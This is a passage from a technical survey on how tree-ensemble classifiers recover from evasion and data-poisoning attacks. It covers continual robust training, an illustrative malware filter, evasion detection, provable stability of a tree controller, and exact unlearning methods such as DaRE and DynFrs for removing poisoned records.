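Dai and colleagues also propose an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender eventually receives a description of each new attack. A research group might publish the description, or the company's own security team might discover the attack. The defender can then apply the attack to the labelled training data, so it doesn't need to learn from unlabelled and possibly poisoned inputs.

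The easier problem also starts Δt later than adversarial resilience does, when the defender learns about the attack rather than when the attacker acquires it. Until the defender learns about the attack, they have to meet only the loose bound δ_u, so an attack can go unnoticed for a year without violating the definition.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) restate the definition in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* and present what they describe as the first dedicated defence for it. Their version applies the loose bound whenever any known attack is less than Δt old, and the tight bound otherwise. This closes the gap for attacks in quick succession, but the tight bound may then never apply, as when Δt is eight days and a new attack appears every week.

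Their defence trains a neural network against the first attack and then fine-tunes it briefly whenever a new one appears. A penalty during training discourages the network from changing its class scores much under attack. The reason for the penalty is a bound on the difference between a model's errors, L₁ and L₂, under two attacks. With high probability over a sample of n instances,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ c · (1/n) Σ [r₁(x_i) + r₂(x_i)] + D.

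Here r₁(x) and r₂(x) are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the class scores of x. The constant c limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D shrinks as the sample grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that withstands one should do nearly as well against the other.

The bound assumes a loss that is limited in size and has no sudden jumps. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, and the count of errors jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound does not apply directly to either. The bound also describes a finished model and does not guarantee that fine-tuning will produce a good one by a deadline.

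The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and introduced four attacks in order: a change limited in Euclidean distance, a slight spatial distortion, an L-infinity change and a colour shift. The table shows the share of images on which the network withstood every attack known at each stage.

| Attacks known | Fine-tuned on the newest attack | Newest attack, with penalty | All known attacks, with penalty |
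|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial training) | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 19.2% | 34.9% |

The first column shows severe forgetting. After the network learned to handle L-infinity changes, its accuracy under spatial distortion fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. The penalty helped even before the network had seen an attack. After initial training, accuracy under spatial distortion was 48% with the penalty and 2% without it.

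With the method in the last column, the final update took about three and a half hours. Training a new network against the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61 hours and scored slightly higher, at 37.4%. On two other image datasets, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning, and Dai and colleagues say it is still unclear which approach is best.

Even in the last column, the error on known attacks rose from 30% to 65%. A company would have to set δ_k to at least 0.65 for this defence to satisfy the definition through all four stages. Some decline is unavoidable, because adding an attack to K cannot lower the worst-case error of the best possible model. These figures are also optimistic, because programs that search for attacks can miss some.

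*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) still identifies forgetting as an obstacle to sustained robustness. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case where the defender has only a few examples of each new attack. More encouragingly, *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) reports that performance tends to level off as a defence adapts to more attacks, so later attacks may require less adjustment. All of this evidence comes from measurements on neural networks.

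*Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023) applies statistical models from software engineering to measure and predict how an image classifier recovers from known attacks. These predictions extend past trends, so they cannot guarantee recovery from an attack that behaves differently.

### An illustration with a malware filter

In an invented example of how the definition could apply to trees, a company filters files with a boosted ensemble and sets δ_k at 10%, δ_u at 40%, δ_c at 3% and Δt at 48 hours. Its test set has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files. Nobody alters the harmless files, so A(x) for each of them contains only the file itself.

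Attackers already know how to pad files with useless data. On Monday at noon, they also begin adding unnecessary calls to system functions, which raises several other features. The company works out which features can change and by how much, then trains a second version of the filter. A complete verifier gives these results:

| Condition | Limit | Version | Errors among 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
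| Padding only, Monday noon | 10% | first | 160 (8%) |
| Both attacks, Monday noon | 40% | first | 600 (30%) |
| Both attacks, Wednesday noon | 10% | second | 170 (8.5%) |
| No attack | 3% | first, then second | 40 (2%), then 50 (2.5%) |

The company has met all four conditions on its test set. The definition concerns the whole population of files, so sampling error matters too. For the second version, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way at the 95% level, which puts the upper end of the error rate just below 10%.

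An existing kind of verifier can handle all of this. The mixed-integer program by Kantchelian and colleagues can include rules about which features change together, and it can allow the attacker to pad a file and add calls at the same time.

Verification uses up part of the 48 hours. At one minute per malicious file, checking 1,000 files takes almost 17 hours on one processor, although several processors can share the work. A large-spread ensemble would be much faster to check, but the company may have to train it with a wider spread if the new attack can change a feature by more than the old one could.

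A quick search can reject bad candidate classifiers before the full check. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) restricts the search to the features that attacks on a given ensemble tend to use, on average about 19% of all features. The restricted search had an average false negative rate of 6.4%, so failing to find an attack does not prove that a candidate is robust.

The company also has to rerun the old attack on every file. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* points out that an update meant to improve robustness can make some previously unsuccessful attacks succeed. The second version's 170 errors could include 20 files that the first version classified correctly under every attack, and an attacker who kept old files could find them by trying those files again.

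All these checks show that the company recovered once. The definition requires recovery from every new attack, so a proof would have to show that the update procedure always delivers a good enough model within 48 hours. That could fail for several reasons:

- No good enough model exists. If attackers can give 250 of the malicious files the same features as 250 different harmless files, every classifier makes at least one error in each pair, or 12.5% overall. The matching method of Vos and Verwer can find such cases before anyone starts training.
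- A good model exists, but the training algorithm does not find it.
- The verifier does not finish in time.
- The company learns about the attack too late.

A company can guarantee part of this by blocking the release of any new version until a verifier has certified it. This keeps a worse model out of use but doesn't guarantee that a better one will be ready by a given deadline.

### Detecting attacks on deployed trees

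Under adversarial resilience, Δt includes the time before someone notices a new attack. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023) look for attacks by examining the combination of leaves that an input reaches, which they call its output configuration.

Most possible combinations of leaves never occur in the training data. For a housing dataset with 20,600 examples and eight features, an ensemble of eight trees of depth 5 has 385,214 possible combinations. An attack moves an input into different leaves in enough trees to change the prediction, and Devos and colleagues expect the resulting combination to be unusual.

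Their OC-score compares an input's configuration with those of correctly classified training examples that have the same predicted label. The score is the number of trees in which the input's leaf differs from that of the closest such example. Suppose a file reaches leaves (2, 1, 1, 3, 3) in five trees and the ensemble predicts "harmless". If the correctly classified harmless training files have configurations (2, 1, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4, 3, 1), the file differs from the first in two trees and from the second in three, so its score is 2. The system flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

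Devos and colleagues prove that inputs with rare configurations have higher scores on average than other inputs. The proof assumes that no two comparisons in the ensemble are identical, and that examples with similar configurations are scarce around the rare ones. The second assumption is already close to the conclusion. The theorem concerns averages, so it does not guarantee a high score for any particular attack.

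The evaluation covers eight datasets and four attack methods. Two of the methods look for the smallest successful change, which usually produces a wrong answer with low confidence. The other two tend to produce wrong answers with high confidence. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GROOT is a method for training robust forests.

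| Detector | Attacks | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | low confidence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| OC-score | high confidence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Model's own uncertainty | low confidence | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model's own uncertainty | high confidence | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor (a general anomaly detector) | low confidence | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
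| Local outlier factor | high confidence | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The model's own uncertainty is enough to catch an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary, but it is much less useful when the attacker goes further past the boundary. The OC-score works well in both cases.

Half of the inputs in these tests were attacks, a far larger share than most systems would see. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of ordinary inputs, and that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among a million inputs, it catches 900 attacks and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

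Recovery makes a lower detection rate acceptable because the company needs to notice only one attack of each new kind. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each attack, it misses ten in a row about one time in 1,000. The company could therefore raise the detector's threshold and have fewer alarms to investigate. This calculation fails if the new kind of attack systematically gets low scores.

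The four attack methods were designed to fool the ensemble and took no account of the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to evade it by looking for an altered input that both changes the prediction and stays close to a reference configuration. The 2016 mixed-integer program has a variable for every leaf, so the attacker can limit the number of differing leaves by adding a simple constraint. A defender can run the same program on a given instance. If it has no solution for any reference configuration, the detector will flag every successful attack on that instance within the assumed attacker set.

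*Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) tested the OC-score on networks inside cars. The score separated attacks from ordinary messages almost perfectly, but computing it took 6.3 milliseconds per message on one dataset and 31.5 on the other, and a fast car network allows only about 0.11. The paper's detector, Maverick, replaces the search through reference examples with a single large neural network that learns to reproduce normal configurations. Maverick was about as accurate as the OC-score and took less than 0.08 milliseconds per message.

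Maverick is fast, but it slows recovery because the company has to retrain Maverick's network whenever it retrains the tree ensemble. Retraining the network took between 21 and 199 minutes in the experiments, and that time also counts towards Δt. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that an attacker could poison the reference examples and so change what the detector treats as normal.

### A tree that provably returns to balance

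Control engineers have long proved that a system returns to its target after a disturbance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved this for a decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their method, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate a stronger controller, usually a neural network.

The system's state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The tree takes these four numbers as input and outputs how hard to push the cart left or right. In the usual version of the task, as *MoËT* (2019) describes it, an attempt ends if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, if the cart moves too far from the centre, or after 200 steps.

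The tree is fixed and has no memory, but its output changes the state of the cart and pole, which determines the tree's next input. The system as a whole can therefore recover. Control engineers call the system stable if there is a region around the balanced state, written 0, from which it always returns towards 0.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the balanced state, positive everywhere else in the region, and always falling as the system moves. In a simple example, the state is one number s that changes at the rate −s + s³. If V = s², then V changes at the rate −2s²(1 − s²), which is negative for every s between −1 and 1 except 0. The system therefore returns to 0 from any starting point in that range. From s = 2, the rate of change is 6, so s moves further away from 0.

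For the cart and pole, Bastani and colleagues choose a quadratic V and use an optimisation program to find the largest ρ such that V falls wherever it is at most ρ. The program proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Their tree has one comparison and two leaves, and each leaf computes the push as a linear function of the state. The proof concerns the leaf that contains the balanced state.

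Bastani and colleagues define the tree's safe region as the part of that leaf where V is at most ρ. The proof also needs a region of the form "V is at most some value" to fit entirely inside the leaf. V cannot rise on the way back, so a state that starts in such a region stays in it. Without this condition, a state near the edge of the leaf could cross the threshold before turning back, and the other leaf would then control the cart. A threshold far from the balanced state leaves room for such a region, and they suggest training the tree to put the threshold there.

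The calculation took 3.9 seconds. The region it found includes every state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of balance. An angle of 0.03 is about 1.7 degrees if the unit is radians.

A tree could do well in tests without being stable. The first one they extracted kept the pole up for all 200 steps, but neither it nor the neural network it imitated was stable, because the task rewards only keeping the pole from falling. For the proof, they had to train a second tree to imitate a different controller that was designed to be stable.

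The result depends on several assumptions:

- The equations of motion are known. The proof replaces them with a polynomial approximation of degree 5 and does not account for the approximation error.
- The disturbance is small and no other follows while the system returns.
- There is no deadline, since the proof shows only that the state approaches balance over time.

The last gap is easy to fill for the linear approximation from which they choose V. Their conditions make V fall at a rate of at least 2V/λ, so V at least halves every 0.35λ units of time. The program also determines the constant λ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines V.

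The malware filter has no such equations. Its state changes when attackers invent a new technique or staff retrain the model, and nobody has a formula for how much each retraining will reduce the error. Unlike a gust of wind, attackers can also study the filter's weaknesses before choosing their next move.

The same paper gives an example closer to recovery through an update. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with 31 nodes to play a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They tried to prove that the ball always returns to the upper half within a fixed number of steps, 40 with their settings. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss.

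They added a node to the tree that chooses a safer move in that situation, ran the verifier again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. But a person had to study the failure and devise the repair, and the paper leaves automatic repair to future work.

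## Recovering from poisoned training data

Unlike evasion, poisoning damages the trees themselves and can affect later inputs from anyone. The damage comes from particular training records, so if the defender can find those records and remove their influence, the classifier returns to what it would have been without them. Recovery from poisoning can therefore be defined exactly, which isn't true of recovery from a new kind of evasion.

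Some attackers poison training data to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Others plant a backdoor by adding records that pair an unusual pattern, such as one feature at its maximum, with the label they want. The trained classifier then gives that label to any input with the pattern.

### How one false label moves a threshold

A learning algorithm picks each threshold by how well it separates the labels. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for a group of records is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share with one of the two labels. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. To score a threshold, the algorithm multiplies the impurity on each side by the number of records there and adds the results. It then chooses the threshold with the lowest score.

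Suppose ten files have the values 1 to 10 for a single feature. Files 1, 2, 3 and 6 are harmless, and the other six are malicious. A threshold of 3 leaves three harmless files on the left, with no impurity, and six malicious files and one harmless file on the right. The score is 7 × 2 × 6/7 × 1/7, or about 1.71. An attacker then relabels file 5 as harmless. The table compares the two best thresholds before the attack, after it, and after the defender deletes file 5:

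| Training data | Score at 3 | Score at 6 | Threshold chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.71 | 2.67 | 3 |
| File 5 labelled harmless | 2.86 | 1.67 | 6 |
| File 5 deleted | 1.67 | 1.60 | 6 |

With the threshold at 6, the tree classifies files 4 and 5 as harmless, so one false label has caused it to miss two malicious files. Deleting file 5 does not repair the tree, because doing so also discards a correct example that the original threshold depended on. The defender has to restore the true label to return the threshold to 3.

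In a deeper tree, a new threshold near the root also changes which records reach the nodes below it, so the damage can spread further.

### An attack designed for trees

In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present a poisoning attack in which the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. They describe it as the first such attack designed for decision trees. The attacker can flip the labels of up to k records but cannot change their features.

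An attacker cannot feasibly try every set of k labels to flip, since there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 records from 1,000. A greedy attacker can instead try flipping each label on its own, train a new tree each time, keep the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeat. This still requires training up to 2.5 million trees to choose 500 flips among 5,000 records.

Timber chooses the same flips with less computation. A flip affects a split only by changing how many labels of each class are on each side, so each split has only four kinds of flip to consider. For every node, Timber uses this to work out which records could change label without changing the best split. When it tests a flip, it follows the record down the tree to the first node where the split might change, and retrains only the subtree that starts there. A second version saves more time by accepting the first flip that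 lowers accuracy.

On Spambase, a set of emails, Timber took about three hours to flip 10% of the labels, compared with almost seven for the plain greedy attack. On Musk2, a set of molecules, it took 1 hour 41 minutes, while the greedy attack had not finished after ten hours.

The table shows the damage to random forests after Timber flipped 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive instances that the forest classifies correctly.

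| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after | F1, before | F1, after | F1 with relabelling | F1 with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.96, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.99, 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.94, 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.96, 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The accuracy of 0.88 on Musk2 is only slightly better than a classifier would achieve by labeling every molecule negative, because 85% of them are negative.

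The last two columns show existing defences. Relabelling gives a training record the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. Bagging trains many classifiers on small subsets of the data and combines their votes. Both worked well on Breast Cancer, where a tree with a single comparison already reaches an F1 score of 0.95. On Musk2, neither recovered half of the loss.

These results apply to a very well-informed attacker and small forests of 7 to 15 trees. Calzavara and colleagues did not attack boosted ensembles, because flipping a label there can also change the earlier trees, and therefore the errors that each later tree has to correct. Retraining one subtree is then not enough to measure the effect of a flip.

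### Proving that poison could not have changed an answer

A defender who suspects poisoning but cannot find it may still be able to show that it did not affect a given prediction. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) assumes that an attacker has added up to n records, so the clean training set is the current one minus up to n unknown records. If every such set would produce a tree that gives the input x the same label, poisoning did not change that label.

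Training a tree on each possible set quickly becomes impossible. With 1,000 records and n = 10, there are about 10^23 sets. The proof tool, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation, as the robustness verifier silva does, but it describes many training sets at once instead of many inputs. The description consists of the current records and the number n of them that may be false. Antidote then imitates training:

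1. For each possible split, compute the lowest and highest score that could result from removing up to n records. Keep every split that might be the best one.
2. For each remaining split, keep only the records on the same side as x, up to n of which may still be false.
3. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. Compute the lowest and highest possible share of each label among the remaining records. If one label's lowest share is above every other label's highest share, the prediction is proved.

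Antidote never builds a whole tree, because the input x being classified follows only one path through it. In the paper's small example, there are 13 black and white points, and up to two may be poisoned. The best split is the same whichever two points are removed, and it leaves seven white points and two black ones on the side of x. The white share is 7/9, but it could be as low as 5/7 if both poisoned points are white, or as high as 1 if both are black. Antidote can therefore show that x is classified as white in every case without training the 92 possible trees.

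Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on images of the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images and 100 test images. For 38 of the test images, it proved that up to 64 poisoned training images (about 0.5% of the data) could not have changed the prediction of a depth-2 tree. Proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10^174 possible training sets.

The main difficulty is that several splits may remain possible. Antidote can merge the resulting cases into one description, which is fast but imprecise, or follow each case separately. On black-and-white versions of the images, with depth 3 and the same 64 false records, merging proved 15 predictions robust in an average of 0.7 seconds, while following each case separately proved 52 in an average of 32 seconds. At depth 4, following separate cases took over 15 minutes on average.

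Antidote is sound but incomplete, so a prediction without a proof may still be safe. Its proofs cover only single trees and attacks that add records. They do not cover Timber's flipped labels, because the clean training set would contain a correctly labelled record that is missing from the current one.

### Dividing the data among forests

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that limits each training record's influence. The defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains one forest on each part, and takes a majority vote. A hash function, which turns a record's feature values into a number that looks random, helps divide the data.

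With fixed random seeds, a flipped label can change only the forest that trains on it. If 21 forests vote 18 to 3, seven flipped labels can at worst reduce the vote to 11 to 10, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but eight could reverse it. This reasoning may fail for inserted records, because Anisetti and colleagues assign the hashed records in turn to keep the parts of the training set equal in size, and one extra record could shift others into different parts.

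Even a unanimous vote of 21 forests guarantees the prediction against only ten flipped labels. The experiments flipped at least 10% of the labels, about 163 records on Musk2, so they measure how well the vote tolerates random errors, not how many flips the guarantee covers. The table gives accuracy on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | One forest | 5 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
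| Musk2 | none | 91.9% | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| | 10% | 88.4% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| | 25% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| Android malware | none | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| | 10% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| | 25% | 87.7% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Spambase | none | 94.9% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| | 10% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| | 25% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

Five forests seem better than 21 unless the poisoning is very heavy. With 21, each forest trains on so little data that accuracy suffers even without an attack. On Spambase, a single forest trained on data with 10% false labels beat 21 forests trained on the same data.

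Random flips are also much weaker than well-chosen ones. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered a single forest's accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points on these datasets, while Timber's flips lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points on its own datasets. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different forests and class balances.

### Deleting records from a random forest

If the defender knows which records are false, the obvious remedy is to delete them and train again. Exact unlearning aims for the same result with less work. Let A(D) be the model that algorithm A trains on data D, and let R be a method that removes the record z from a trained model. R is exact if, for every possible model h,

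P[R(A(D), D, z) = h] = P[A(D without z) = h].

The definition compares probabilities because training a forest involves random choices, so even two ordinary training runs can give different models.

Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, do this with DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests. At each node, a DaRE tree considers only a random sample of thresholds for each feature it examines. The node stores how many training records reached it and how many of them are positive. For every candidate threshold, it also stores how many records go left and how many of those are positive. Each leaf stores its own two counts and a list of its records.

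To delete a record, the program starts at the root and does the following:

1. Subtract the record from all the counts it contributed to, and recompute the candidates' scores from the new counts.
2. If the current threshold is still the best, move to the child node that the record went to and repeat.
3. If another threshold is now better, collect the remaining records from the leaves below and retrain the subtree from this node down.
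4. If the record's leaf is reached without any retraining, remove the record from the list and update the leaf's prediction.

In the ten-file example, the poisoned root stores 10 files, 5 of them malicious. A threshold of 3 sends 3 files left, none malicious, and a threshold of 6 sends 6 files left, 1 malicious. After file 5 is deleted, the root has 9 files, and the threshold of 6 sends 5 of them left. Threshold 3 now scores 1.67 and threshold 6 scores 1.60. The lower score is better, so the threshold stays at 6 and the program does not need to look at any other file. DaRE forests can also add records. If the defender adds file 5 again with its correct label, the scores become 1.71 for threshold 3 and 2.67 for threshold 6, and the program retrains the tree with a threshold of 3.

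The result matches full retraining because the training algorithm scores candidates using only these counts. If the best threshold is unchanged, a tree trained without the deleted record would also split there and send the same remaining records to each side. The same reasoning then applies one level down. If the best threshold has changed, the program retrains the subtree on exactly the records that full retraining would send there. A candidate threshold must also lie between neighbouring values with different labels. If a deletion leaves a candidate that no longer does, the program draws a new one.

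Retraining takes the most computation near the root, where a node holds the most records. Brophy and Lowd therefore offer a version that chooses the features and thresholds in the top levels at random. Those nodes hardly depend on the data, so a deletion rarely changes them.

Across 14 datasets, the standard version deleted an average of 257 records in the time that ordinary retraining took to remove one. Randomizing the upper levels of the trees raised the average to between 366 and 1,272, depending on how much accuracy the developer was willing to sacrifice, up to one percentage point. An adversary who chose, for each deletion, whichever of 1,000 random candidates required the most computation reduced the standard version's average to 52.

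The price is memory. On HIGGS, the particle-physics dataset, the DaRE forest needed 44 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary forest.

These speed-ups assume that the developer would otherwise retrain after every deletion, as might happen with privacy requests that arrive one at a time. A company cleaning up after an attack would more likely delete all the false records together. On HIGGS, one deletion took 0.283 seconds on average, so deleting 100,000 records (just under 1% of the dataset) would take almost eight hours, while retraining once took 1.3 hours.

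### Faster deletion in large batches

*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the retraining needed to remove a poisoned record by using each record in only a fraction q of the forest's trees. With 100 trees and q = 0.1, a record appears in 10 trees, each trained on about a tenth of the data. Retraining those 10 trees takes about a hundredth of the work of retraining 100 trees on all the data.

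DynFrs also postpones retraining. When a deletion changes the best split at a node, the program marks the node and discards the subtree below it. Further deletions that reach a marked node need no extra work there, because the later retraining will account for them. To classify an input, the program rebuilds only the path that the input follows. Wang and colleagues proved that the method is still exact.

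Even without postponed retraining, DynFrs was 22 to 523 times as fast as DaRE at deleting records one by one. With q = 0.2, it had the best predictive score of the six models on six of nine datasets, though often by a small margin, so limiting each record to a few trees seems to do little harm to accuracy. Postponing retraining will slow some of the first predictions after a large clean-up.

### Deleting records from boosted trees

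Each tree in a boosted ensemble is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Deleting one record can change the first tree, and therefore the targets of every later tree, even for records that nobody deleted. The argument that makes DaRE exact therefore fails for boosted ensembles.

One response is to make the trees less dependent on each other. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* describes how DeltaBoost does this by using each record in only some of the trees and rounding the values that pass from one tree to the next.

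*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual form of boosting but gives an approximate result. The method stores the derivatives of the training loss for each record, which measure how the record's score should change. After a deletion, it goes through the trees in order, recomputes how good each split is and retrains subtrees where necessary. Most of the time saved comes from two shortcuts. The method keeps an old split if it still ranks among the best 10% of candidates, and it updates the stored derivatives only when it has retrained a subtree.

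On the HIGGS dataset, with 5.5 million training records, deleting one record took 3.4 seconds, while training a new model with LightGBM took 211 seconds. Deleting 1% of the records took 81 seconds. Another library could train a new model in 14 seconds on a graphics processor, so the speed advantage of deletion over retraining depends heavily on the hardware when many records must be removed.

They also tested recovery from a backdoor directly. The table shows how often the attacker's pattern produced the wanted label.

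| Dataset | Never poisoned | Backdoor added | Backdoor records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covtype | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. This is strong evidence that deletion can undo a backdoor, although the rate stayed slightly above the clean model's on all four datasets. The approximation may explain the difference, but Lin and colleagues do not separate its effect from chance here.

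*FUTURE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives up more exactness to handle any kind of tree ensemble. It replaces every yes-or-no comparison with a smooth function, so that an input near a threshold goes partly left and partly right. Standard optimisation methods can then adjust the thresholds to make the predictions for the deleted records as uncertain as possible while preserving the predictions for the others. The method then copies the new thresholds back into the original trees. The ensembles kept about 98% of their test performance after 20% or 40% of the data was deleted.

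However, maximum uncertainty is a questionable target, because a model trained without a record can still classify it confidently from similar records, and after poisoning the defender usually wants a confident, correct answer. FUTURE also does not change the leaves' predictions, so a leaf whose label came from false records keeps that label. Chen and colleagues also tested FUTURE on a backdoor, but they report accuracy on clean data, which a backdoor may barely affect.

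A developer who needs an exact result can use SISA, a simpler and more general technique that *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) describes as one of the first exact methods to avoid full retraining. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one model, which can itself be a boosted ensemble.

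The division resembles the one Anisetti and colleagues use, so the same design can limit the damage from poisoning and speed up the repair. But the time saved depends on where the false records are. If 100 of them are spread at random over 21 parts, each part has less than a 1% chance of containing none, and the developer will probably have to retrain every model.

### What exact unlearning guarantees

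Exact unlearning guarantees a model equivalent to one trained without the deleted records. If an attacker only added records and the defender deletes all of them, the new model is equivalent to one that was never poisoned. If the attacker flipped labels, the defender must also restore the correct labels.

The guarantee doesn't cover finding the false records, since the deletion method needs a list of them. If an attacker adds 500 records and the defender finds 450, exact unlearning produces a model still trained on the other 50. In their backdoor test, Lin and colleagues gave the method the complete list. A real defender might have to rely on something like the neighbour-based relabelling that Timber largely withstood on Musk2. The search may well take longer than the deletion, which matters for a company with a deadline like the one in adversarial resilience.

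Brophy and Lowd warn that someone who can use the model before and after a deletion may be able to work out which records were removed. After a poisoning attack, the attacker could use this to learn which false records the defender missed.

Some of the damage can also remain in settings chosen before the clean-up. If the developer used poisoned data to choose the tree depth or the alarm threshold, deleting records from the model does not correct those choices.

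The restored model may also be as easy to evade as any other model trained on the same clean data. If the clean-up changed the trees, earlier robustness certificates no longer apply, and the developer has to run the robustness verifier again. In a large-spread ensemble, a retrained subtree could also put a threshold too close to one in another tree, which would make the fast verifier inexact. The developer could forbid such thresholds during retraining, but each tree would then depend on the others, and DaRE's proof of exactness relies on the trees being independent.
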